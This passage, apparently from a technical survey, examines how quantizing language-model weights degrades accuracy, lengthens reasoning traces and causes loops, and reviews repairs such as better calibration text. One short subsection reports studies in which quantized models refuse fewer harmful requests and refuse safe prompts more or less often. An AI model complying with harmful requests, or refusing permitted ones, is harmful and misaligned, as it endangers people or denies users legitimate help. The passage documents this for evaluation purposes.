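| 4B | 95.4 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 2.5 |
| 8B | 95.9 | 89.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 2.2 |
| 14B | 98.1 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 8.4 |

At 3 bits, the 1.7B model keeps 70% of its common-sense performance but less than a quarter of its reasoning performance. At 2 bits, larger models no longer retain more than smaller ones. The reasoning tests are fairly undemanding, though, since three of the four are multiple-choice and only GSM8K requires a written solution.

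### Why the same rounding hurts GSM8K most

The weights of a quantized model contain the same errors whatever text it reads. To explain why some tasks suffer more, Zhou and colleagues compared the energy of a layer's correct output with the energy of its error. Let w be the weights for one output, δ their rounding error, and H the Hessian for the task's own text. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

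$$\frac{w^\top H w}{\delta^\top H\delta} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}\times\frac{w^\top H w/\|w\|^2}{\delta^\top H\delta/\|\delta\|^2}$$

The first fraction on the right measures magnitude, or how large the weights are relative to their errors. The numerator of the second fraction measures signal, or how strongly the task's activations excite the original weights, and its denominator measures alignment, or how strongly the same activations excite the errors. In decibels, the ratio becomes magnitude plus signal minus alignment, or M + S − N in the paper's notation.

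In the earlier GPTQ example, the weights are (0.4, 0.4) and the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so the signal is 1.9.

| Method | Errors | Magnitude | Alignment | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | −0.4, −0.4 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPTQ | −0.4, 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 6.9 |

GPTQ's errors are larger, but they point in a direction that the activations hardly excite, so the output is much more accurate.

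In real models, lowering the bit width mainly worsened the magnitude term. At 3 bits, SpQR had the smallest relative errors and weak alignment, while AWQ's errors were fairly small but more closely aligned with the activations. For a given GPTQ model, the magnitude term is the same on every task, so only signal and alignment can differ. GSM8K had a lower signal-to-noise ratio than HellaSwag and WikiText-2, mainly because its activations aligned more closely with the rounding errors.

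This probably has to do with calibration, because GPTQ minimizes error on the calibration text. If so, calibrating on mathematics should help, as it did for the 1.5B reasoning model. In these measurements, the models only read prompts and worked examples, so the results don't include any extra damage from mistakes a model makes while writing its own solution.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

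Each layer adds new rounding errors and also changes the errors it receives from the layers before it. Zhou and colleagues describe both effects with a simple recurrence:

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

R_l is the squared error entering layer l, divided by the squared size of the correct values. Q_l is the new error from quantizing that layer, measured the same way. The gain G_l is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives. It was measured by passing the damaged input through the original, unquantized layer.

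Suppose a model has 30 layers and each adds an error of Q = 0.01. The first layer receives no error, so R starts at zero. If G is always 1, the errors simply add up, and the final value is 30 × 0.01 = 0.30. If G is 1.1, the sum becomes

$$0.01\times\frac{1.1^{30}-1}{1.1-1}\approx 1.64$$

The error now has more energy than the signal, although no layer adds more error than before. With G = 0.9, the total would be only about 0.10.

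Early layers also matter much more when the gain is above 1. With G = 1.1, the first layer's error grows by a factor of 1.1²⁹, or about 16, before it reaches the output, while the last layer's error doesn't grow. Halving Q in every layer would lower the total error from 1.64 to 0.82, while reducing the gain from 1.1 to 1 would lower it to 0.30.

In 3-bit Qwen3 models, most of the error at every depth came from earlier layers. The 0.6B and 1.7B models amplified this error through much of the middle of the network, while the larger models passed it on at about the same size, except in a few isolated layers that amplified it. The larger models also added less new error in most layers. Both differences help explain why the larger models keep more of their accuracy.

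The recurrence reproduced the measured errors well, even though it leaves out how old and new errors interact. However, its gains come from the same models, so the match is not an independent prediction. The gains may also be misleading because they use the total energy of all channels, which a few very large activations can dominate. In a separate check, a similar total-energy ratio correctly ranked two model sizes by retention 48% of the time, no better than chance, while the median channel's ratio did so almost 90% of the time. Larger models also accumulate less error when measured by the medians, so that finding is more secure than the exact gains.

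The study covers only weight quantization. At W4A4, rounding the activations adds more error in every layer, so the gains may not be the same.

### Rerunning the safety tests

Quantization can also change which requests a model refuses, even when its other scores hold up. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, text quality fell by less than two points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Refusals collapsed at 6 bits in one model and only at 2 bits in others,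 so the safe cache width depends on the model. Harmless requests also need testing, because quantization can change how often models refuse them. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised refusals of safe prompts by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B but lowered them by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also found shifts in both directions and concluded that a general loss of ability didn't explain them.

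## Reading reasoning traces for damage that accuracy hides

A benchmark score depends only on the final answer, so it can hold steady while the text before the answer gets much longer. Lian and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, to 4 bits with plain round-to-nearest. The quantized model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six reasoning tests, slightly above the original's 74.8%, but its reasoning traces were 43% longer on average, so users would wait longer for similarly accurate answers.

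### How a small error changes a long solution

At each position, a model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Quantization shifts the logits a little, which matters most when the leading tokens have similar logits. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and rounding changes the gap between their logits by 0.5. If one was ahead by 5, its probability falls from 99.3% to 98.9%, and the text nearly always continues as before. If the two were tied, the odds change from 50–50 to 62–38.

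Such close choices often determine whether the model finishes or reconsiders. Suppose it has found an answer and is equally likely to stop or to write "Wait" and check again, and that it faces the same choice after every check. If p is the probability of "Wait", the expected number of extra checks is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when the two options are equally likely. Shifting the logit difference by 0.5 toward "Wait" raises this to 1.65. The extra checking is then 65% longer on average, although the arithmetic in each check may still be correct.

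*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* compared the next-token predictions of the 16-bit and 3-bit AWQ versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on identical text. The KL divergence between their predictions at each position in the text had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 16-bit model's uncertainty there. On average, divergence was highest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at digits, mathematical symbols and formatting.

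Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a small shift can't change much where one token already has nearly all the probability. In a second, more direct experiment, lowering the logits of 50 hesitation words shortened the model's traces by 12 to 23% without reducing average accuracy. Doing the same to 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

The study also used GPT-5 to sort the model's mistakes on MATH-500. At 16 bits the model failed 72 of the 500 problems, including 19 where it had reached the right answer but then failed to commit to it. With 3-bit AWQ it failed 265, including 139 of this kind. One problem asked for the largest eight-digit binary number. The 3-bit model soon reached 255, but its trace then turned to whether "eight-digit" meant something else, and it never finished. The 16-bit model finished in about 1,100 tokens.

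Penalizing the hesitation words cut these abandoned answers from 139 to 58 and total failures from 265 to 194. The paper's main accuracy figures use the best-scoring penalty strength for each setting, which inflates them. The 16-bit model also gained 2.1 points in the same way, so part of the improvement is unrelated to quantization.

### What to log

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) records five signs of damage for every trace. All are quick to compute, but they mean little without the same figures for the 16-bit model.

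| Sign | How to measure it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Reasoning tokens per problem, as a mean and a median | Higher cost; a mean far above the median points to a few runaway traces |
| Repeated passages | The same 20-token sequence at least four times within 1,024 tokens | A loop |
| Token limit | Share of traces that stop only because they reach the limit | Solutions that would have gone on longer |
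| Unclosed trace | Share that never write the marker ending the reasoning | Failure to finish |
| First answer | Position of the first answer a program can extract | Whether the model failed to find an answer or failed to stop |

Across 17 pairs of model and test, when precision dropped from 16 bits to 2, accuracy tended to fall more where loops increased more (correlation −0.85). The correlation was −0.83 for hitting the limit and −0.73 for length. Where accuracy fell furthest, however, the first answer tended to come earlier than in the 16-bit model's traces. This is probably because traces without an answer are left out of the average, and those that remain are mostly from easier problems.

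The 20-token rule only catches word-for-word repetition, so Lian and colleagues also looked for steps that repeat an idea in other words. They turned each step into a vector with an embedding model and measured the share of steps that closely resemble at least one other. If two of five steps make the same point, the score is 0.4. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, 3-bit GPTQ made the Qwen3 models write more steps on most problems and raised the repetition score on many.

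An average trace length close to the token limit is itself a warning sign. *STEPQuant* (2026) studied models with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at every token. With this state quantized to a uniform 4-bit grid, a Kimi model wrote an average of about 63,400 tokens on AIME problems, against a limit of 65,536. Nearly every trace must have run to or near the limit, and accuracy was near zero.

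Trace length alone may not reveal serious damage. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, 3-bit AWQ cut the 8-billion-parameter distilled LLaMA's AIME score from 44.4% to 12.2%, but the model's average trace on AIME grew only from 14,533 to 14,787 tokens.

### The token inflation ratio

Lian and colleagues define token inflation for one test as

$$\mathrm{CTIR} = 100\%\times\frac{\bar\ell_q-\bar\ell_{16}}{\bar\ell_{16}}$$

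where the two ℓ̄ are the average numbers of reasoning tokens written by the quantized and the 16-bit model. CTIR stands for "CoT Token Inflation Ratio", and CoT for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.

They quantized only the weights, to 4 or 3 bits in groups of 128. They tested round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, ParoQuant and HQQ, which needs no calibration text. They ran the tests on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, but the length results cover only the two Qwen models. They set the temperature to 0, so the software always chose the most probable token, and each model wrote one solution per question.

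The worst damage in the accuracy results was to Qwen3-4B with 3-bit AWQ:

| Test | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Tokens, 16 bits | Tokens, 3 bits | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 20.0% | 21,307 | 30,924 | 45% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 89% | 1,139 | 1,529 | 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70% | 44% | 7,796 | 13,876 | 78% |
| BBH (mixed multi-step problems) | 87% | 78% | 2,674 | 7,599 | 184% |
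| LiveCodeBench | 15% | 2% | 13,459 | 61,590 | 358% |
| MBPP | 92% | 41% | 4,692 | 49,609 | 957% |

Average inflation was 276%, while the average score on three general tests (HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU-Pro) fell by only 3.3 points. Someone who ran only the general tests would have had little reason to reject the model.

The 276% increase is a plain average of the six percentages, so MBPP accounts for more than half of it, and the median is 131%. AIME traces are already long, which leaves less room for a large percentage increase. A few runaway traces can also skew the average over 100 questions. If five of the MBPP solutions each ran 32,000 tokens longer, average length would rise by 34% even if the other 95 stayed the same. The fall on AIME, from 23 problems solved to 6, is far too large to be noise, but a change of a point or two on 100 questions could easily be noise.

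Other 3-bit methods lengthened Qwen3-4B's traces less, except for HQQ, which lengthened them by 292%. GPTQ lengthened them by 49% and ParoQuant by 25%. On the 30-billion-parameter model, 3-bit GPTQ lengthened traces by 19%, AWQ by 33% and HQQ by 60%.

The extra tokens don't seem to come only from failed solutions that run long. Lian and colleagues split the larger model's questions by whether the 16-bit version had answered them correctly, and found more inflation on the ones it had. They conclude that quantization makes the model write more to reach answers it can still get. But that group also includes questions the quantized model got wrong, so the split is inconclusive. Comparing only questions that both versions answered correctly would be a better test. The quantized versions that kept their accuracy are more persuasive evidence. With 3-bit GPTQ, the larger model averaged 74.7%, a tenth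 of a point below the original, but still wrote 19% more.

The same thing happened, more mildly, when the models had to call software tools over several turns. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-4B made about as many tool calls as before quantization (7.85 against 7.56) but wrote 13% more reasoning, and its success rate fell from 52.1% to 50.9%. At 3 bits, the success rate dropped to 31.4%, but the reasoning was only 14% longer than before quantization. The test limited reasoning to 4,096 tokens per step, which may have cut off the longer traces.

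### When longer traces cancel the speedup

The time a solution takes is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. If quantization makes each token a times as fast to produce and lengthens the trace by a fraction r, the whole solution is

$$\frac{a}{1+r}$$

times as fast. With a 1.3-fold speedup, 30% more tokens cancel the gain exactly. At 49% inflation, as with 3-bit GPTQ on Qwen3-4B, each token has to be about 1.5 times as fast just to break even.

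Lian and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 1.4 for 4-bit weights at batch sizes of 1 to 16. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to answer their BBH questions at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits. GPTQ lengthened the BBH traces by 27.8%, so with a speedup of 1.25 the formula gives about 291 seconds for the 4-bit run.

The break-even point depends on the hardware and software. On the Nvidia L4 card described earlier, where the speedup is 3.59-fold, traces could more than triple in length before the speed advantage disappeared.

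Longer traces slow a busy server more than the formula suggests, because each trace takes up space on the chip while other requests wait. Lian and colleagues controlled trace length directly in a test with Qwen3-30B on an H100. Making traces 10% longer raised the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word of the answer from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds and cut throughput by about 15%.

Simple attempts to shorten the traces often lowered accuracy. An instruction not to restate earlier steps cut 4-bit GPTQ's MBPP traces by 30% but lowered accuracy from 90% to 81%. Telling the model "do not think" at 4 bits cut tokens by 16% with no loss of accuracy. At 3 bits, every such instruction lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Penalizing all repeated tokens also shortened AIME traces but often clearly reduced accuracy, presumably because a proof has to reuse its symbols.

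Changing the calibration text was more effective. Qwen3-4B, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ and calibrated on Wikipedia text, averaged about 28% accuracy and 30,000 tokens per solution. Calibrating on the model's own mathematical solutions instead raised accuracy to 65% and cut the length to 12,000 tokens. Quantization-aware training did slightly better, with 68% accuracy and 9,500 tokens.

### Failing to find an answer and failing to stop

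At 2 bits, runaway traces become the main problem. Alimaskina and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with GPTQ-type 2-bit weights, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,000 tokens. They distinguish two failures by where the first answer appears in the trace. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before it has produced any answer. In a commitment failure, it produces an answer and then keeps checking or restating it.

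Qwen3-32B looped mainly on hard tests such as AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3-8B looped on almost every test, including PIQA and WinoGrande, two commonsense tests that need hardly any calculation.

A short token limit hides much of the text a low-bit model generates after its first answer. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 16-bit model became more accurate as the limit rose. The 2-bit model's accuracy stayed nearly flat while its traces grew, and a larger share of each trace came after its first answer. A speed test with a 4,000-token limit would cut off most of this wasted text and make the 2-bit model look faster than it is in use.

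They sorted the 17 pairs of model and test into four groups, by how much accuracy the 2-bit model lost and how often it closed its traces. They then tried two remedies. In the first, the 16-bit model wrote a short plan and the 2-bit model carried it out. The second, loop rescue, checked for repeated 20-token sequences. If an answer had appeared before the loop, the software returned that answer. Otherwise, it restarted the problem with the 16-bit model.

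| Group | 16 bits | 2 bits | Traces closed at 2 bits | With plan | With loop rescue | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 95.3% | 93.7% | 99.8% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Less accurate, traces intact | 87.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Unstable traces | 85.8% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
| Collapsed | 73.8% | 17.0% | 40.5% | 20.1% | 53.0% | 56.2% |

The researchers defined the groups by accuracy and closed traces, so how each group responded to the remedies is more informative than how the groups differ on those two measures. Plans did almost nothing for models that finished their traces normally but got facts or commonsense relations wrong. They helped most where the model could still do much of the reasoning but lost track of how to reach the answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 80.6% with a plan and to 87.2% with both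 remedies, compared with 93.0% at 16 bits.

In the unstable group, the average trace was 12,222 tokens long at 2 bits and 1,792 at 16 bits. The 2-bit models produced each token 1.6 to 3 times as fast as the 16-bit models, but solved problems at less than a quarter of their speed when running one at a time. Loop rescue made them 2.2 times as fast as the 16-bit models.

In the collapsed group, loop rescue raised Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%, but mostly because the 16-bit model took over. The group as a whole ran only 1.09 times as fast as at 16 bits. The method also needs the 16-bit model to be available. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that adds about 64 gigabytes to the 2-bit version's 8, so the method doesn't help anyone who chose 2 bits to save memory.

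These findings apply to GPTQ-type 2-bit weights. A method such as QuIP# might avoid part of the damage, but Alimaskina and colleagues could not run it with current serving software. Four-bit models did much better. In NVFP4, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 84.8% to 80.9% and Qwen3-32B's from 86.2% to 85.3%, and at least 99.9% of traces closed. Counting unclosed traces would therefore miss the smaller model's four-point loss.

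### Which mathematical errors increase

A program can easily detect loops, but finding a wrong step in an otherwise tidy solution requires reading it. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions by seven Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. These are ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write short numbered solutions. AWQ and GPTQ quantized the models' weights to 4 bits, and SmoothQuant quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits.

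DeepSeek-R1 located the first wrong step in each failed solution and classified the error. Four other models judged each solution too, and people decided the cases where fewer than three of the four agreed with DeepSeek-R1. The automatic labels matched the final human judgment in 97.2% of 9,908 failures.

There were four classes. A conceptual error misunderstands the problem or ignores one of its conditions, a method error uses the wrong procedure or formula, an execution error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, and a reasoning error is a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones. Adding up the counts for all seven models gives these shares:

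| Failures | Conceptual | Method | Execution | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures at 16 bits | 61% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| New failures with 4-bit AWQ | 62% | 16% | 21% | 1% |
| New failures with 4-bit GPTQ | 63% | 17% | 20% | 1% |
| New failures with 8-bit SmoothQuant | 59% | 18% | 20% | 2% |

"New" failures are problems that the 16-bit model solved and the quantized one didn't. Method and execution errors grew from about a quarter of failures to 37%, and Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly damages these two areas. Conceptual errors, however, remain by far the largest class. In an earlier paper on Llama models alone, they had instead concluded that quantization mostly hurts conceptual and computational reasoning.

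A more basic problem with the comparison is that the first row covers problems that were too hard for the 16-bit model, while the others cover problems it could solve. People make different mistakes on problems within their reach than on ones beyond it, and the mix of errors in the other rows may be what any model's occasional slips look like. SmoothQuant at 8 bits hardly changed the models' MATH scores, yet its new failures have nearly the same mix as those of 4-bit AWQ. (SmoothQuant's counts for the largest and smallest Qwen models are identical in every column, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.) Rerunning the 16-bit model and classifying its errors on problems it solved in only one run would be a useful control.

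The near disappearance of reasoning errors doesn't mean that quantized models reason more soundly. Each solution gets one label, for its first error, and reasoning errors tend to come late, so an early algebra mistake keeps any later gap in logic from being counted.

Li and colleagues report that first errors tend to come early and carry through to the answer, but their example of an execution error occurs at step 8 of 9. The problem asks for the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed both squares correctly, then set −34 + c equal to 1 instead of 34 − c, and answered 35 instead of 33.

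Small models also began to fail easier problems. Problems from the two easiest of MATH's five levels made up 21% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failures at 16 bits and 25% with AWQ, while the share from the hardest level fell from 31% to 28%.

### Training on the first wrong step

Li and colleagues used the located errors to repair the models. They cut each failed solution at its first wrong step and had a much larger model finish it correctly. Then they trained the quantized model to prefer the corrected version to its own. This took as few as 332 examples and three to five minutes on one GPU. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy before and after:

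| Model | 16 bits | AWQ, before and after | GPTQ, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.0% | 13.8%, 15.2% | 15.4%, 18.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 29.6%, 36.8% | 26.4%, 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 33.2%, 34.6% | 33.6%, 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.6% | 8.2%, 9.4% | 8.6%, 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.2% | 21.0%, 26.4% | 21.8%, 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0% | 29.0%, 38.4% | 31.2%, 40.6% |
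| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 42.4%, 45.6% | 41.6%, 46.0% |

Eight of the 14 quantized versions ended up above the 16-bit score, but the smallest Qwen model had lost half its accuracy and recovered almost none of that loss. On GSM8K, every Llama version improved, while five of the eight Qwen versions got worse.

The 16-bit scores are also a weak baseline. Before the experiment, Li and colleagues had trained all the models to write numbered steps, which did more harm than 4-bit rounding and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 87.0% to 75.5% at 16 bits. The 16-bit models also didn't get the repair training, so some of the gain may come from extra mathematics training rather than from undoing the damage.

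In a control on the two 3-billion-parameter models, the targeted examples raised MATH-500 accuracy by about 8 points, averaged over AWQ and GPTQ, while the same number of randomly chosen mathematics problems raised it by about 3. Training on the same failed problems with complete solutions from the start was worse than training on the random problems, so locating the first error mattered.

### Whether mild quantization lengthens traces

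Liu and colleagues wrote in their summary that, contrary to expectations, quantized models don't produce longer outputs, whereas Lian and colleagues call longer outputs widespread. In the body of their paper, Liu and colleagues limit their claim to models that lose little accuracy and say that aggressive quantization can lengthen outputs, especially in small models.

The next table shows the change in average trace length, then the change in accuracy, in points. The first five rows come from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, which tested five of the models that Liu and colleagues used. The last two come from Lian and colleagues. Every row compares average token counts across tests, so Qwen3-4B's figure for 3-bit AWQ is lower than the 276% above.

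| Model | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +10%, −3.3 | +16%, −2.2 | +34%, −10.7 | +149%, −19.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | +7%, +1.6 | +4%, −1.3 | +22%, −7.5 | +23%, −6.2 |
| Distill-LLaMA-8B | −1%, −0.8 | +4%, −3.2 | +33%, −11.6 | +5%, −14.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | −4%, +2.0 | −2%, −0.3 | −3%, −5.3 | +14%, −4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | +2%, −1.0 | +5%, −0.9 | +3%, −6.4 | +6%, −6.1 |
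| Qwen3-4B | +11%, −0.9 | +7%, +0.7 | +43%, −5.4 | +223%, −26.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | +1%, −0.2 | +11%, −0.7 | +13%, −0.1 | +31%, −6.4 |

At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ change trace length by less than 12% in every model but the smallest, and in two models the traces were slightly shorter with GPTQ. Most of these increases could come from a few long traces. Since 11 of the 14 changes are increases, a small real increase is likely, but it would cancel only part of a 1.3-fold speedup. The 43% increase with round-to-nearest shows that 4-bit quantization doesn't always keep the increase small.

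At 3 bits, small models clearly produce longer outputs, though the size of the increase depends on the test conditions. In the later study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit AWQ averaged 38,793 tokens on LiveCodeBench. Liu and colleagues limited outputs to 32,768 tokens, so they could not have measured an average that long.

Lian and colleagues always took the most probable token, which probably produced more loops. In Alimaskina and colleagues' test of the 2-bit Qwen3-32B, this setting raised the share of looping traces from 18.0% at a temperature of 0.6 to 28.8%, and lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 60.6%. Qwen's developers recommend 0.6, so the largest inflation figures may overstate what ordinary users would see. Nobody has yet run the same 3-bit models at both settings.

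### Whether AWQ matches GPTQ

Liu and colleagues recommended AWQ for quantizing weights, while Lian and colleagues found that GPTQ preserves both accuracy and length better. At 4 bits, the two methods are never more than three points apart in the seven models above, and neither is consistently better.

At 3 bits, GPTQ beats AWQ by a wide margin on the two smallest models and by six points on Qwen3-30B. On four others, the two methods are within three points of each other. AWQ leads by eight points on Phi-4, but a formatting mismatch caused that model to score 0% on LiveCodeBench even at 16 bits, so its averages are hard to trust.

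Differences in calibration text explain much of the confusion, because GPTQ depends heavily on that text. Switching from Wikipedia to mathematical solutions raised 3-bit GPTQ's accuracy on Qwen3-4B by about 37 points, more than the 21-point gap between GPTQ and AWQ. With Wikipedia text, GPTQ's 28% would have been well below AWQ's 45.7%. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that AWQ is much less sensitive to calibration text.

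On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, two teams measured similar losses with 3-bit AWQ, 13.4 and 14.5 points, but very different losses with GPTQ, 27.0 and 11.6 points. Calibration text can't fully explain that difference. For a small reasoning model at 3 bits, GPTQ calibrated on the model's own solutions is the better first choice, and AWQ is safer when only general text is available.

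## Recovering lost reasoning

Quantizing a low-bit model again with better calibration text takes the least compute of the available repairs, and retraining it with simulated rounding takes the most. Using extra bits for a few sensitive weights, or choosing a different model size, falls between the two. Plans and loop detection can fix individual answers, but neither changes the damaged weights. The repairs that take little compute work only if the model still computes roughly the right things, so this is worth checking first.

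### Degraded signals and broken computation

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, asked whether 2-bit models fail for the same reason as 4-bit ones. They used GPTQ to quantize the weights of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested whether each model could give simple facts, such as a country's capital, as the next word. Llama-3.1-8B got 7,777 facts right at 16 bits. At 4 bits it missed 2,116 of those, or 27%, although its MMLU score fell by only two points. The other three models each missed about 12%.

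At 4 bits, the correct answer usually stayed among the model's five most probable words. At 2 bits its rank fell into the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the" instead.

To find where the answers were lost, the researchers examined the models' activations on the facts that the 4-bit version had missed. One test, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the model's output matrix, which gives the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Another test copies the 16-bit model's activations for one token at one layer into the quantized model and lets it continue.

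| Check | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the logit lens | Appears in the middle and later layers, but weakly | Never appears |
| Copying in 16-bit values for the fact's subject in an early layer | Raises the answer's probability | Has almost no effect |
| Attention | Nearly as focused as at 16 bits | Spread over many tokens |
| Gate values with the wrong sign | Few | Over 30% |
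| Cosine similarity of the feed-forward output to the original | About 0.8 | Near 0 |

The gate passes positive values and suppresses most negative ones, so a wrong sign can switch a channel on or off. Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit pattern "signal degradation" and the 2-bit pattern "computation collapse".

Researchers could repair much of the 4-bit damage without training. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most of the damage came from the first few layers. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, restored about two-thirds of the missed facts. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the damage built up evenly across the layers, so the researchers protected the weights with the highest kurtosis instead, which restored 40% and 34% of the missed facts, respectively. Amplifying the logits from the layer with the most confident prediction raised recovery to between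 64% and 81%.

The model probably missed some of these facts by so little that any change in rounding could have corrected them. An ordinary 4-bit AWQ version of Llama, with no repair, got 28% of the facts that the GPTQ version missed right. The repairs recovered two-thirds, which is well above that, but the recovery figures don't count facts that the model may have started getting wrong because of the repairs.

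The same protections failed at 2 bits, as did EoRA, which adds a small high-precision correction to each layer. Rounding only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on the facts that the 4-bit model had kept. Rounding the first six cut it to 2.5%, even though the other 26 layers were still at 16 bits.

By these signs, 3-bit models belong in the same category as 4-bit models. Their main activation directions partly recovered in the deeper layers, and with AWQ the correct answer still emerged late in the network. But GPTQ at 3 bits lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 56.8% to 10.2%, so a degraded model can be nearly useless for multi-step problems. The repair experiments tested only factual recall, and only at 4 and 2 bits.

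An engineer can run a simple version of this check by comparing each layer's output in the quantized and 16-bit models on a few dozen prompts. If the similarity drops to near zero in the early layers, better calibration text is unlikely to help. The model may still not need training, because a different quantizer may avoid the collapse at the same bit width. QuIP#, for example, kept Llama-2-7B usable at 2 bits with only brief training.

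### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

At 3 bits, the choice of calibration text can matter more than any other part of GPTQ. Switching from Wikipedia text to the model's own mathematical solutions recovered 37 of the 45 points that 3-bit Qwen3-4B had lost. Lian and colleagues found that calibrating on the model's own solutions to programming problems also gave better accuracy and trace length than using Wikipedia text, web pages or chat dialogues.

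This repair adds no memory and takes no longer than ordinary GPTQ, apart from the time to generate the text. Retraining with DiscQuant, which learns how to round the weights by training the whole model at once, reached 68%, only three points more. The study's main results give 67.1% for what appears to be the same GPTQ model, so the real difference may be only about one point.

Mixture-of-experts models need more calibration text, because a rarely used expert may receive very little of it. Jokar points out that if an expert receives fewer tokens than it has input channels, its Hessian has no inverse, and GPTQ can run only with damping. The MoEQuant method has the model generate calibration text that gives all the experts enough tokens.

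The calibration problems should resemble the ones users will bring but must not overlap with the test problems. If scores improve in mathematics but not in other subjects, or if reasoning traces stay much longer than the original model's, calibrating on the new text has not repaired enough of the damage.

### Extra bits for sensitive parts

The option with the next-lowest overhead is to keep some of the model at higher precision, as SpQR does for single weights. Hardware handles whole matrices more easily, and some matrices matter much more than others. Zhou and colleagues rounded one type of matrix at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the 2,116 facts that the model had lost under full 4-bit quantization. The model retained 90% of them with only the query and key matrices at 4 bits, 54% with only the value matrices, and 50% with only the down-projections.

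The value matrices make up only about 2% of a layer's weights in this model. Raising them from 4 bits to 8 would add less than 0.1 bits per weight on average, so they are obvious candidates for protection. The down-projections hold over a quarter of the weights, so raising their precision by the same amount would add far more. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, no single type of matrix stood out.

In mixture-of-experts models, the extra bits can go to particular experts. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compares two versions of Mixtral 8x7B that both take 13.1 gigabytes. The version with 2 bits for every expert averaged 58.7% on eight tests, while the version with more bits for sensitive experts and fewer for the rest averaged 62.6%. The mixed-bit version scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU but only 1.6 points higher on MathQA, where it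 reached 30.2% and guessing gives about 20%. Using 3 bits for every expert raised the average to 70.9% but took 19.3 gigabytes.

Extra bits are worth keeping only if the mixed-precision model outperforms a uniform-precision model of the same total size. They won't help much if the damage is spread evenly across the weights.

### A larger model at fewer bits

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can also choose a different model. If N_q billion parameters get b bits in groups of G, and N₁₆ billion stay at 16 bits, the weights take about this many gigabytes:

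$$M = \frac{N_q\,(b+16/G) + 16\,N_{16}}{8}$$

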